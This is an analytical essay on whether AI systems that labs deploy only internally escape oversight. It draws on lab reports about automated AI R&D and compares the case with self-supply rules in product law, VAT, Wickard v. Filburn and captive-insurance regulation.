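# Oversight of AI systems that labs build only for their own internal use

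## What are internal-only AI systems, and how much do labs rely on them?

An internal-only AI system is one that its developer uses in its own work but does not make available to anyone outside the company. These developers are mostly frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The labs use AI to write code, run experiments and help build their next models, and some of the models they use for this have not yet been released. Most AI oversight starts when a company sells or releases something, so internal-only systems can fall outside it. Financial regulators dealt with a similar arrangement long before AI in captive insurers, which are insurance companies that cover the risks of the firms that own them.

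A model is a trained neural network, which consists of an architecture and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is a model plus what surrounds it in use, including its standing instructions, the databases it can search, its tools and its permissions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early and long paper on internal-only AI, focuses on systems because these surroundings strongly affect what a model can do. For example, the same model can be used in two systems, a public chat window where it only returns text and an engineering agent that edits a company's code.

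Deployment means putting a system to working use. In external deployment the users are customers or the public, while in internal deployment they are inside the organisation that built the system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also distinguishes internal deployment from development. A system moves from development to deployment once it performs tasks and produces value for the company.

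Many models are used only internally for a period before release. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI ran GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. But labs have reasons to extend this period. A capable enough model can do the work of AI researchers, who are a lab's scarcest and most expensive staff, and releasing the model lets competitors use it too. Stix and colleagues expected that labs might one day gain far more from using a system themselves than from selling access to it. They also pointed to Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system and which would therefore probably keep every earlier system in-house.

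### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about which AI systems count as internal-only. Some define the category by who can use the system. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) classifies models by task instead. It counts any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", the ones that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure, even if outsiders can use the same model. These tasks include AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces new models), machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The paper departs from the older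 wording because that wording excludes models that do safety-critical work inside a lab and are also on sale.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how the exclusivity test and the task test differ. OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that its use inside the company is nearly universal, and Charnock and colleagues quote an OpenAI disclosure that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The exclusivity test leaves Codex out because it is publicly available, but the task test includes it because monitoring a training run is among the most privileged tasks. The results are probably reversed for an unreleased model that a company uses to study its users' behaviour and tune their feeds, a kind of use that worries Kwon and Casper. The exclusivity test includes that model,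 but the task test probably leaves it out because the work shapes a media product rather than the development of AI.

The exclusivity test applies to systems and the task test to models, which complicates the Codex case. A copy of Codex with access to OpenAI's private code and training runs is arguably a different system from the one subscribers get, even if the underlying model is the same, and no outsider can use that copy. Kwon and Casper seem to read their own definition this way, since one of their opening examples is Claude Code, a public Anthropic product, configured to access the company's proprietary codebase. On that reading, the two definitions agree about most AI R&D and differ only on public products that do privileged work in the same form that customers get.

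The exclusivity test is useful for oversight because it identifies the systems that no outsider can try. Its weakness is that a lab could take a system out of the category by offering it to a few customers, without changing how its own staff use it.

### How internal use differs from public use

Stix and colleagues wrote that internal AI systems differ from publicly released ones in configuration, access and application, and Kwon and Casper used the same three categories a year later. Much of this was inference in 2025, and Stix and colleagues called their account of the systems themselves speculative because outsiders could see so little.

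**Configuration.** Before releasing a model, a lab usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage limits. Some or all of these safeguards can be missing inside the lab. The standard example is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, including those the public version would refuse, and is used in research where refusals get in the way. Labs have reasons for looser internal settings: the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company controls the environment, and safeguards often reduce performance somewhat. It is harder to establish how common these settings are. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as reported by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, but their testimony, though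 informed, is not a count.

An internal research system might be able to run code on its developer's servers and change the developer's production software, neither of which a public chatbot can do. Stix and colleagues sorted the possible permissions into reading, writing and executing. An agent working on training software could need all three to read the lab's private code, write a change, merge it into the shared codebase and run an experiment on the lab's computers to see whether the change helped. When they wrote, good practice was for a human engineer to review the code before the merge, but they doubted that human review could keep up as the volume grew.

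Employees can also have deeper access than customers, who work through a metered and logged interface. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the system's standing instructions, loosen its behavioural guidelines or connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper point out that this lets a careless or malicious insider redirect the whole system. Internal systems can also be linked, so that one may decide which others to invoke, with few humans watching, and the combination can behave in ways that no single system does on its own.

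**Applications.** Internal AI systems can work on a lab's most sensitive projects, above all on AI itself, while external systems mostly serve outside customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and supervising training, and research. AI systems now take part in both. A model may also generate training data for its successor, or help run the evaluations that measure what a new model can do and how it behaves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper quote this remark and conclude from it that choices about internal use help decide which products the public later gets, and when.

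### How much labs rely on AI for their own research

Most of the evidence about internal-only AI systems comes from the labs. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI employee who worked on the company's September 2026 figures wrote that, by default, AI's contribution to its own improvement "will only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs".

The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers coding agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step programming and research tasks. OpenAI took tasks that its researchers had delegated to agents, sorted them by how long a person would need, and estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to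 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. Udinmwen (2026) also reported the 25% figure in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

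The rise since March could reflect better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both, because the mix of tasks changed over those months. The percentages also cover only delegated tasks, and people tend to delegate what they think will work, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do.

In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day, which comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these figures at the list prices that outside customers pay. A lab that supplies itself doesn't pay those prices, so the figures are a better measure of how much AI is used than of how much money is spent. Usage has also been growing fast. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated that rate from the company's recent data.

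On average, each researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that early in September the company had put the figure at about three days of agent work for every day of human work. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Running time measures activity, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

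Researchers gave mixed accounts of how useful AI was to their work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Yet the people OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

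OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the earlier instalment of the series, said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

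Anthropic reports a similar trend, using a different measure. By its own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index rests partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact figure is uncertain. Anthropic staff also reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, a model that the company used widely in-house before releasing it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, urges great caution about such self-reported gains. Using data from inside the company, METR later estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

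These figures all measure internal deployment in the broad sense, not reliance on internal-only systems. Much of the work runs through products that anyone can buy. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than fifty times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT, both public, in June 2026 as in November 2025. How much the unreleased models add depends partly on how far ahead of the public ones they are.

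### The gap between internal and public models

There is one rough public estimate, for Anthropic, in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*. This short post of 24 November 2026 argues that labs should do their internal R&D only with models they have released.

Brinton measures the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models in points on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The points have no natural meaning, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Brinton used a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which plots Anthropic's internal and public models by date. For each day from late February to late September, Brinton subtracted the public score from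 the internal one, then averaged the differences to get about 5 points. The average is 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable, and 4.5 on another count.

Dividing the 5-point lead by a rate of progress converts it into time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's own trend estimates, gives a rate of 15.5 points a year for the older trend and 28.8 points a year since the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The lead is therefore a little under four months at the older rate and about two at the newer one. Brinton's seven months all fall in the faster period, so two months better describes the lead that Anthropic's staff had over its customers, though Anthropic now makes nearly as much progress in two months as it did in four before.

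The estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on Epoch's index, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the whole gap. An average over seven months also smooths out the jumps. The newsletter analysis put the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about 8 points, read by eye from a graph, so the gap may have been well above 5 points on some days. The chart also dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If a smaller group had a model earlier, as seems likely, its lead over the public was longer.

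## Why does oversight usually begin with a sale or a release?

Laws on product safety usually start to apply when a product changes hands. In the European Union the key event is "placing on the market", when a manufacturer or importer first supplies an item for distribution or use in the EU (European Commission guide to product rules, Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). A loan or a gift counts as well as a sale, but there must be an offer or agreement between at least two people or organisations. A firm that builds something only for its own use has supplied nobody, so most of these rules never apply.

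### What a transaction gives a regulator

A sale or release gives a regulator a date. Under the EU rules, a product must meet the requirements in force on the day it goes on the market, so the manufacturer knows when testing must be finished and an inspector knows which version of the law to apply. Self-supply, or making something for one's own use, may have no such day. Kwon and Casper point out that an AI model can pass gradually from experiments to everyday use inside a company, with no single moment that clearly counts as deployment.

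Inspectors also need to know what they are inspecting. The EU rules apply to each individual item, and a substantially modified item can count as a new product that needs a fresh assessment. Customers help keep a product stable because they build their own work around a particular version. Labs face less of this pressure with internal systems. Staff can retrain a model on the company's own code, connect it to other models or split it into several variants. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a lab assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily through February. By then its abilities may have changed a great deal, even though each change looked minor.

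A transaction also involves an outside party whom the law can protect. Buyers usually know less about a product than its maker does, and much of product law exists to make up for this. The EU rules place duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, but none on the end user. A firm that supplies itself is both manufacturer and end user, so there is no buyer who knows less than the maker and needs protection.

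Regulators hear about faults in released AI systems from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors, whether or not the developer wants them to. If a system stays in-house, only the company's own staff can report a problem, and they may risk their careers by doing so.

Finally, a regulator can forbid a sale or order a recall. A ban on sales has no effect on a firm that never meant to sell, and Kwon and Casper found this weakness in a proposed US federal AI law whose main sanction is a ban on release. To stop internal use, officials need the power to find out what a company is doing on its own premises and order it to stop, which is much more intrusive than blocking a sale.

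Some regulators do have such powers. Kwon and Casper cite US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies, which must submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Oversight can therefore begin without a sale, but the legislature then has to find another way, such as a licence to operate, to set when oversight starts, what it covers and what penalty applies.

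### Two arguments for leaving self-supply alone

Two arguments of principle also support starting with the sale. The first is that when a product's maker is its only user, nobody else needs protection. Health inspectors visit restaurants but not home kitchens, mainly because the public eats only at restaurants. The second is that owners bear their own losses, so they already have a reason to be careful. A company that writes its own accounting software, for example, risks losing its own records if the software fails. Both arguments have been important in the regulation of captive insurers.

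Both arguments depend on the losses staying inside the firm. If a boiler that a firm built for its own use explodes and injures the neighbours, people outside the firm need protection even though nobody bought the boiler. The firm bears the neighbours' losses only if a court makes it pay, and only as far as it has the money.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second limit matters. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000 to other people. Society's expected loss is 10 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only about 1, because it cannot lose more than the 100 it has. A precaution that removes the risk for 3 a year is therefore worth buying from society's point of view, but it would cost the firm more than it saves.

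Now suppose the possible loss is only 50. The firm can pay that in full, so its expected loss is 0.5, the same as society's. For both, the precaution is worth buying at 0.3 but not at 3.

| | Possible loss of 1,000 | Possible loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Society's expected loss per year | 10 | 0.5 |
| Firm's expected loss per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth paying 3 to remove the risk, for society? | Yes | No |
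| Worth paying 3 to remove the risk, for the firm? | No | No |

Society's expected loss from a possible accident is the probability of the accident times the harm, while the firm's is the probability times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If a firm has assets of 100 and a precaution would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does 1,000 of harm, the precaution is worth up to 10 to society but only up to 1 to the firm. The firm would need assets of more than 300 for spending 3 on the precaution to be in its interest. If the harm were 50, the precaution would be worth the same to both, provided that the courts make the firm pay for the harm it does.

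Shavell (1986) worked out the theory behind this example in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court awards against it. Shavell showed that such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, and that this causes two problems.

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may take too little care, as with the precaution above, or do too much of the risky activity. Suppose the activity is worth 2 a year to the firm and nothing to anyone else. The firm gains 2, expects to lose 1 and carries on. Society would be better off if it stopped, because even the cheapest way to run the activity safely costs 3. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, just because it could never be made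 to pay more than it has.

Limited assets weaken the incentives of firms that sell their products, too. But those firms must also follow rules that apply once they sell something, while a firm that builds only for its own use may be restrained mainly by the fear of its own losses.

### Ways to correct the incentive

The form of liability has some effect on a firm's incentive to be careful. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that the negligence rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a careful firm escapes liability.

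To see why, suppose that the precaution costing 3 only halves the chance of an accident, from 1% to 0.5%, and that the firm is worth 400. Society should still buy the precaution, because 3 plus the remaining expected loss of 5 is less than the expected loss of 10 without it. Under strict liability the firm won't buy it, because its expected cost is 4 without the precaution and 5 with it (3 for the precaution plus an expected loss of 2). Under the negligence rule it will, because its only cost is then 3, which is less than 4. A firm worth 100 would refuse under either rule.

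Legislators can also make insurance compulsory. A firm worth 100 would rarely choose to insure against a loss of 1,000, since nine tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. If the law requires full cover, the firm has to pay a premium of about 10, so the risk costs it as much as it costs society. If the insurer can check that the firm has taken the original precaution, which removes the risk, it can waive the premium, and the firm will spend 3 to save 10. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same and the firm has no reason to take any care. Shavell thought that insurers could often verify equipment easily, but that behaviour, such as how well a nuclear operator trains its staff, would be much harder to check.

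Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that this can exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. The earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some owners who could easily pay the $100,000 and might run the plant fairly safely.

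Direct safety regulation avoids the problem of firms lacking the assets to pay for the harm they cause, because a firm has to take precautions before it may start. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, which is difficult when the firm understands the technology better than anyone else. Safety rules also do little to reduce the amount of risky activity, since a firm that follows them still does not pay for the harm it can be expected to cause. Shavell also considered criminal penalties, which can deter people who have little money to lose but are costly for society to impose.

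All of this weakens the case for exempting self-supply from oversight when the possible harm is large compared with what the owner could pay. The case is still fairly strong for small harms and for harms to the owner's own property.

### Can the law reach self-supply?

If rules apply only to sales, firms have a reason to do more for themselves. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that governments often treat a market transaction differently from the same transaction inside a firm, and gave sales taxes and production quotas as examples. A tax or quota that leaves out what a firm makes for its own use encourages firms to grow and bring more work in-house. Coase doubted that such rules were the main reason firms existed, but thought they made firms larger than they would otherwise be. Legislators have since extended some quotas and taxes to cover what firms make for their own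 use, and the best-known American case on the subject is about a quota.

#### Wickard v. Filburn

In the US Supreme Court case *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), Filburn, an Ohio farmer who kept dairy cattle and poultry, challenged a penalty for growing too much wheat. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 gave each farm an acreage allotment, which was meant to keep wheat prices up by limiting supply. Filburn was allowed 11.1 acres for the 1941 crop and sowed 23. The extra land produced 239 bushels, and at 49 cents a bushel he owed $117.11.

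Filburn normally sold some of his wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for his household and kept the rest as seed. He argued that growing and using wheat on his own farm was a local matter. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and in his view this was not commerce.

The Court ruled against him unanimously. It held that Congress could regulate even a local activity that was not itself commerce if the activity had "a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce". Whether the activity was labelled "production", "consumption" or "marketing" did not decide the matter.

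Home-grown wheat could have that effect in two ways. A farmer with wheat in store might sell it when prices rose, which would push them down again. Even if he never sold any, he was using it in place of wheat he would otherwise have bought. The justices wrote, "Home-grown wheat in this sense competes with wheat in commerce." One farm made almost no difference, but many farms together did. The amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average production, which made it the least predictable part of demand.

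The timing of the penalty is also relevant to internal AI. Filburn owed it once he threshed the wheat, whether or not he sold any. If he had cut the extra crop and fed it to his animals as hay, he would have owed nothing. Congress had therefore chosen a trigger (an event that makes a legal duty apply) that took place entirely on the farm.

The ruling settled what Congress was allowed to regulate, but it did not mean that every law about markets covers self-supply. The wheat law covered it because Congress had defined "market" to include feeding wheat to animals whose products the farmer sold, and had applied the penalty regardless of any sale. Congress also exempted small producers, which under the law as amended in 1941 meant farms with no more than 15 acres of wheat.

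The decision also depended on evidence of an economic effect, which the two sides had largely agreed on before the hearing. Filburn also benefited from the programme that restricted him. Farmers in it received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents, and the Court doubted that the programme left him worse off overall.

Congress's power over commerce is wide but not unlimited. According to Jeffrey Sikkenga's commentary on the US Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court did not strike down another major federal law for exceeding that power until *US v. Lopez* in 1995, a case about guns near schools. A frontier lab that uses internal models to build commercial ones looks easier for Congress to regulate than Filburn was, because the results of the lab's internal work reach the market.

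#### Own use in European product law

EU legislators can also make a law cover products that manufacturers build for their own use. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), guidance for makers of nonwoven fabrics, repeats the general rule that a product made for one's own use does not count as placed on the market unless the relevant law covers own use. The Commission's guide in the Official Journal of the European Union gives machinery as an example of this exception. A manufacturer that builds a machine for its own factory has to meet the same kind of requirements as one that sells it. A likely reason is that machines can injure the people who work with them, and those people need protection whether their employer bought the machine or built it.

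#### Value added tax

Legislators went further with value added tax (VAT) and treated some self-supply as a sale. A business normally charges VAT on what it sells and reclaims the VAT on what it buys. But some businesses, including many banks, sell VAT-exempt services, and they cannot reclaim the tax on purchases used for those services. This gives them a reason to make things in-house.

Suppose the VAT rate is 20% and a bank that can't reclaim VAT needs some printing. An outside printer charges 100 plus 20 in tax, so the bank pays 120. If the bank does the work itself, it pays 60 in wages, which carry no VAT, and 40 for paper plus 8 in tax. The total is 108, so the bank saves 12 without being any better at printing. A self-supply rule treats the bank as having sold itself printing worth 100. The bank owes 20 in tax, but the rule lets it reclaim the 8 on the paper, which brings its cost back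 to 120.

HMRC's *VATSC02150*, a page from the UK tax authority's manual, gives two reasons for self-supply rules. They stop a business from gaining an advantage over its competitors by supplying itself, and from avoiding tax that it could not have reclaimed. The UK's former rule for stationery no longer applies to anything printed from materials supplied since June 2002. A current rule, described in HMRC's *VCONST23000*, applies to any business that uses its own labour to put up or enlarge buildings for its own business use.

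These rules are exceptions. The European Commission's *Taxable transactions* explains that VAT normally requires some kind of payment, and that unpaid transactions are taxable only where taxing them prevents avoidance, evasion or unfair competition. Some exceptions are compulsory across the EU, such as the tax on business goods that an owner takes for private use. Others are optional. Article 18 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006) lets member states tax goods that a business makes and uses for its own business, if it could not have reclaimed all the VAT had it bought them from another business.

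In *Gemeente 's-Hertogenbosch v Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2014), the EU Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule to a Dutch town that had an office built on its own land. The town planned to use 94% of the space for its work as a public authority, which is outside VAT. The court held that the town could be treated as making a taxable supply to itself when it first occupied the building. There was no sale price, so the tax had to be calculated from the value of the land and the building.

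## How did regulators come to treat insurers that cover only their owners?

Both arguments against regulating self-supply seem to apply to captive insurers, because a captive's customer is also its owner and is the first to bear its losses. Regulators accepted much of this reasoning and set lighter rules for captives than for insurers that sell to the public, but they did not exempt captives.

### How a captive works

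Suppose a manufacturer sets up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its factories and its liability for accidents (the numbers are invented). Each year the parent pays the captive a premium of $3 million, as it would pay an outside insurer. The captive spends $800,000 of this on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The reinsurers agree to pay the part of any loss between $1 million and $50 million. The other $2.2 million goes to claims and running costs.

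If a fire then does $6 million of damage, the captive pays the parent $6 million and collects $5 million from the reinsurers, so it bears $1 million itself. Other claims, such as a lawsuit by a visitor injured at a factory, may take years to resolve. The captive has to estimate the eventual cost of these claims and set that amount aside as a reserve. In a year with few losses, the captive keeps the surplus, which would otherwise have been an outside insurer's profit.

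The premium moves no risk out of the group, because the $3 million goes from the parent to its own subsidiary. Only the reinsurance makes someone outside the group responsible for a loss. Firms still have reasons to use a captive instead of paying for losses as they happen. The UK's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), lists several in *A tailored regime for captive insurance* (2026), a consultation on new rules. A captive can help its parent control insurance costs, buy directly from reinsurers, and cover risks that commercial insurers exclude or charge a great deal for.

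### From Ohio to Vermont

Frederic Reiss, a property-protection engineer in Youngstown, Ohio, coined the term "captive insurance" in 1955, according to *Captive Insurance Companies* (2026), an overview from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. The name came from the steel industry, where a "captive" mine supplied only its owner. Firms had owned such insurers for decades, but Reiss made a business of setting them up and took the idea to Bermuda in 1962. Bermuda is still the largest home for captives, ahead of the Cayman Islands.

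The Vermont General Assembly passed its captive insurance law in 1981, making Vermont one of the first US states to have one. In the mid-1980s, commercial insurers withdrew much of their liability cover or raised its price steeply, and many firms responded by insuring themselves. For example, seventeen utilities founded Energy Insurance Mutual in 1986 because nuclear operators could not buy directors' and officers' insurance that covered nuclear risks.

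The number of captive insurers worldwide has grown from roughly 1,000 in 1980 to about 8,000 now, and the NAIC estimates that around 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one. Captives in Vermont, their largest US home, had $197 billion in assets at the end of 2020, according to *40 years of captive insurance success* (Bigglestone, Provost and Smith, 2021), a presentation to a meeting of state legislators. By the end of 2025 the figure was $243.6 billion, according to *Captive Insurance Update*, a bulletin from the law firm DRM. Vermont's captives wrote $36.3 billion in premiums that year.

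Of the 707 captives licensed in Vermont at the end of 2025, 477 were pure captives, which have a single parent and insure that parent's group. The asset total is a poor guide to the size of these 477 because it also includes 37 "special purpose financial" insurers. That type is associated with life insurance companies, whose captives raise different problems.

### The bargain in Vermont's law

Vermont exempts captives from its ordinary insurance code, except for the provisions that its captive chapter applies to them. A pure captive can invest its money as it likes unless an investment threatens its ability to pay, and it does not have to join an organisation that sets insurance rates.

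In return, a captive accepts a shorter list of duties, most of which begin before it has insured anything:

- **Licence.** The state's commissioner of financial regulation must license the captive and first certify that it will "promote the general good of the State". The licence runs for up to a year at a time.
- **Approved plan.** The applicant submits its coverages, limits and rates for approval, with evidence about its assets, its managers and the soundness of its plan. It also has to show that the businesses it will insure have adequate programmes for preventing losses. Material changes to the coverage need fresh approval.
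- **Capital.** A pure captive needs at least $250,000, and the commissioner can demand more for riskier business.
- **Examination.** The commissioner must inspect each captive at least once every five years, at the captive's expense.

The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Captive Insurance Financial Regulation* (2017) also requires an annual audit by an independent accountant and a qualified actuary's opinion on whether the captive's reserves are adequate. The commissioner approves the accountant and the actuary. An accountant who finds that the captive has materially misstated its finances to the state must notify the captive's board and then send the same notice to the commissioner within five working days, so the regulator does not rely only on what the owner chooses to report.

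Many of these rules exist because the parent owns the captive. A parent could put $5 million into a captive and borrow it back the next day, leaving the captive with only the parent's promise to repay. The Vermont General Assembly therefore required the commissioner's written approval for any loan from a pure captive to its parent, and banned loans of the minimum capital. Dividends also need approval.

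Captives may not contribute to or benefit from the state's guaranty funds, which pay some claims when an ordinary insurer fails. Other insurers and their customers therefore do not bear the cost of a captive's failure, which makes the lighter rules easier to defend.

The public sees little of this supervision. A pure captive's application, annual report and examination results are confidential, although the commissioner can share them with other regulators and the police. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets standards for insurance regulators worldwide. Its *Application Paper on the Regulation and Supervision of Captive Insurers* (2015) gives one reason for this confidentiality. If people suing the parent could read the captive's accounts, they might learn how much it had set aside for their claims. The IAIS lets supervisors waive public disclosure only if there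 is no threat to the financial system, no public interest in disclosure and nobody with a legitimate interest who would go without information. Captives must still give the information to their supervisors.

### Stricter rules as outsiders appear

The IAIS considers pure captives the lowest regulatory risk because no unrelated policyholders depend on them. The highest risk comes from captives that insure unrelated parties, or that sell compulsory liability cover under which an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. Supervisors should consider treating these captives much like commercial insurers.

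Mentor, the captive insurer of the offshore drilling company ODECO, failed in 1985 after insuring businesses unrelated to its parent. A parent usually knows its own factories and accident history, but it has no such advantage when it insures other companies.

Vermont law recognises several types of insurer between the pure captive and the public insurer. An association captive covers the members of a trade or professional association. A risk retention group is owned by the businesses or professionals it covers. It is formed under a 1986 federal law that lets it insure liability risks nationwide with a licence from one state. The requirements below come from the Vermont General Assembly and the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation, and the numbers of captives come from DRM.

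| | Pure captive | Association captive | Risk retention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose risks it covers | Parent, its group and businesses whose risks it controls | Association, its members and their groups | Its members, who own it |
| Number licensed in Vermont, end of 2025 | 477 | 14 | 82 |
| Minimum capital | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Investments | Free unless they threaten solvency or liquidity | Standard rules or an approved policy | Standard rules or an approved policy |
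| Actuary's opinion due (calendar-year accounts) | 30 June | 30 June | 1 March |
| Annual report to regulator | Confidential | Confidential | Not covered by the confidentiality rule |

Risk retention groups also have their own audit regulation, which includes rules on appointing an audit committee, and they file quarterly statements with the NAIC. Since July 2026, Vermont has barred them from lending to or investing in their members, except under arrangements that existed at the start of that year. A pure captive can still do both with the commissioner's approval.

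A risk retention group covers only its owners, as a pure captive does. But a doctor who owns one five-hundredth of a medical liability insurer has little control over it and probably knows little about its reserves, so the doctor's position is close to an ordinary customer's. Vermont's stricter rules for these groups make sense if the purpose is to protect people who depend on an insurer they can't control, whether or not they own shares in it.

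A captive can also become a commercial insurer. ACE and XL began in the mid-1980s as insurers for groups of large companies that could not buy enough liability cover. They stopped being captives once public shareholders replaced the insured companies as owners.

### Fronting insurers

Some insurance is compulsory because it protects people other than the buyer. In the UK, for example, most employers must insure their liability to injured workers. If an employer could meet this duty by buying a policy from its own subsidiary, the workers might be no better off than if it had bought nothing.

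The usual solution is a fronting insurer, which is fully licensed, issues the policy, and passes most of the risk to the captive. Suppose the employer pays the fronting insurer $1 million, of which it keeps $80,000 as its fee and pays $920,000 to the captive. In return, the captive agrees to reimburse the fronting insurer for claims. An injured worker claims from the fronting insurer, which pays and then collects from the captive. If the captive has no money left, the fronting insurer bears the loss.

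That possible loss gives the fronting insurer a reason to study the captive's accounts, ask for security such as a bank's letter of credit, and refuse business that looks unsound. The IAIS expects fronting insurers to demand the information they need before they deal with a captive, and concludes that supervisors should not have to monitor what a captive tells those insurers.

Fronting also preserves the effect of compulsory insurance on the owner's incentives. In the earlier example, a firm worth 100 had to pay an outside insurer about 10 a year to cover a possible loss of 1,000. If the firm could buy that cover from its own captive, the 10 would stay in the group, and the captive could not pay the 1,000. A fronting insurer that remains liable for the full 1,000 has to charge for the part it could not recover from the captive, or demand security for it. The PRA has proposed that UK captives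 may cover compulsory lines only as reinsurers, for the similar reason that firms could otherwise use captives to get round the legal duty to insure.

Where the law does not require insurance, a captive can cover its parent's liability directly, without a fronting insurer. The PRA accepts this because an injured member of the public depends mainly on the parent's ability to pay, with or without a captive. That is a fair reason to allow the captive, but it leaves the claimant exposed if the parent cannot pay. Fronting insurers can also fail, and the IAIS asks supervisors to watch for many captives relying on a few of them.

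### When is paying yourself insurance?

Tax law raises a more basic question about captives than insurance law does, which is whether a firm's payments to its own captive are insurance at all. The answer matters because a US business can generally deduct an insurance premium from its taxable income in the year it pays, but usually can't deduct money it saves for its own future losses until a loss occurs. To decide whether the payments are insurance, courts look for risk shifting and risk distribution, which the US Supreme Court identified in 1941.

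**Risk shifting** means that the insured party no longer bears the loss. This is a problem for a parent that insures with its own captive, because every dollar the captive pays out reduces the value of the parent's shares in it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once argued that the same was true of the whole corporate group, which it called an "economic family". But a sister company does not own the captive, so if its warehouse burns down, the captive's payment restores its finances and costs it nothing beyond the premium. In a 1989 case about the hospital company Humana, an appeals court allowed deductions for premiums that sister companies paid, but not for the parent's own. The IRS gave up its economic family argument in 2001.

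**Risk distribution** means that the insurer pools enough separate risks for its total losses to become fairly predictable. For example, one captive might insure a single $10 million warehouse, while another insures 100 warehouses worth $100,000 each. If every warehouse has an independent 1% chance of burning down each year, both captives expect losses of $100,000 a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from that average, is about $1 million for the first captive and $100,000 for the second. The second captive's losses are more predictable, so it works more like an insurer and less like a bet by its owner.

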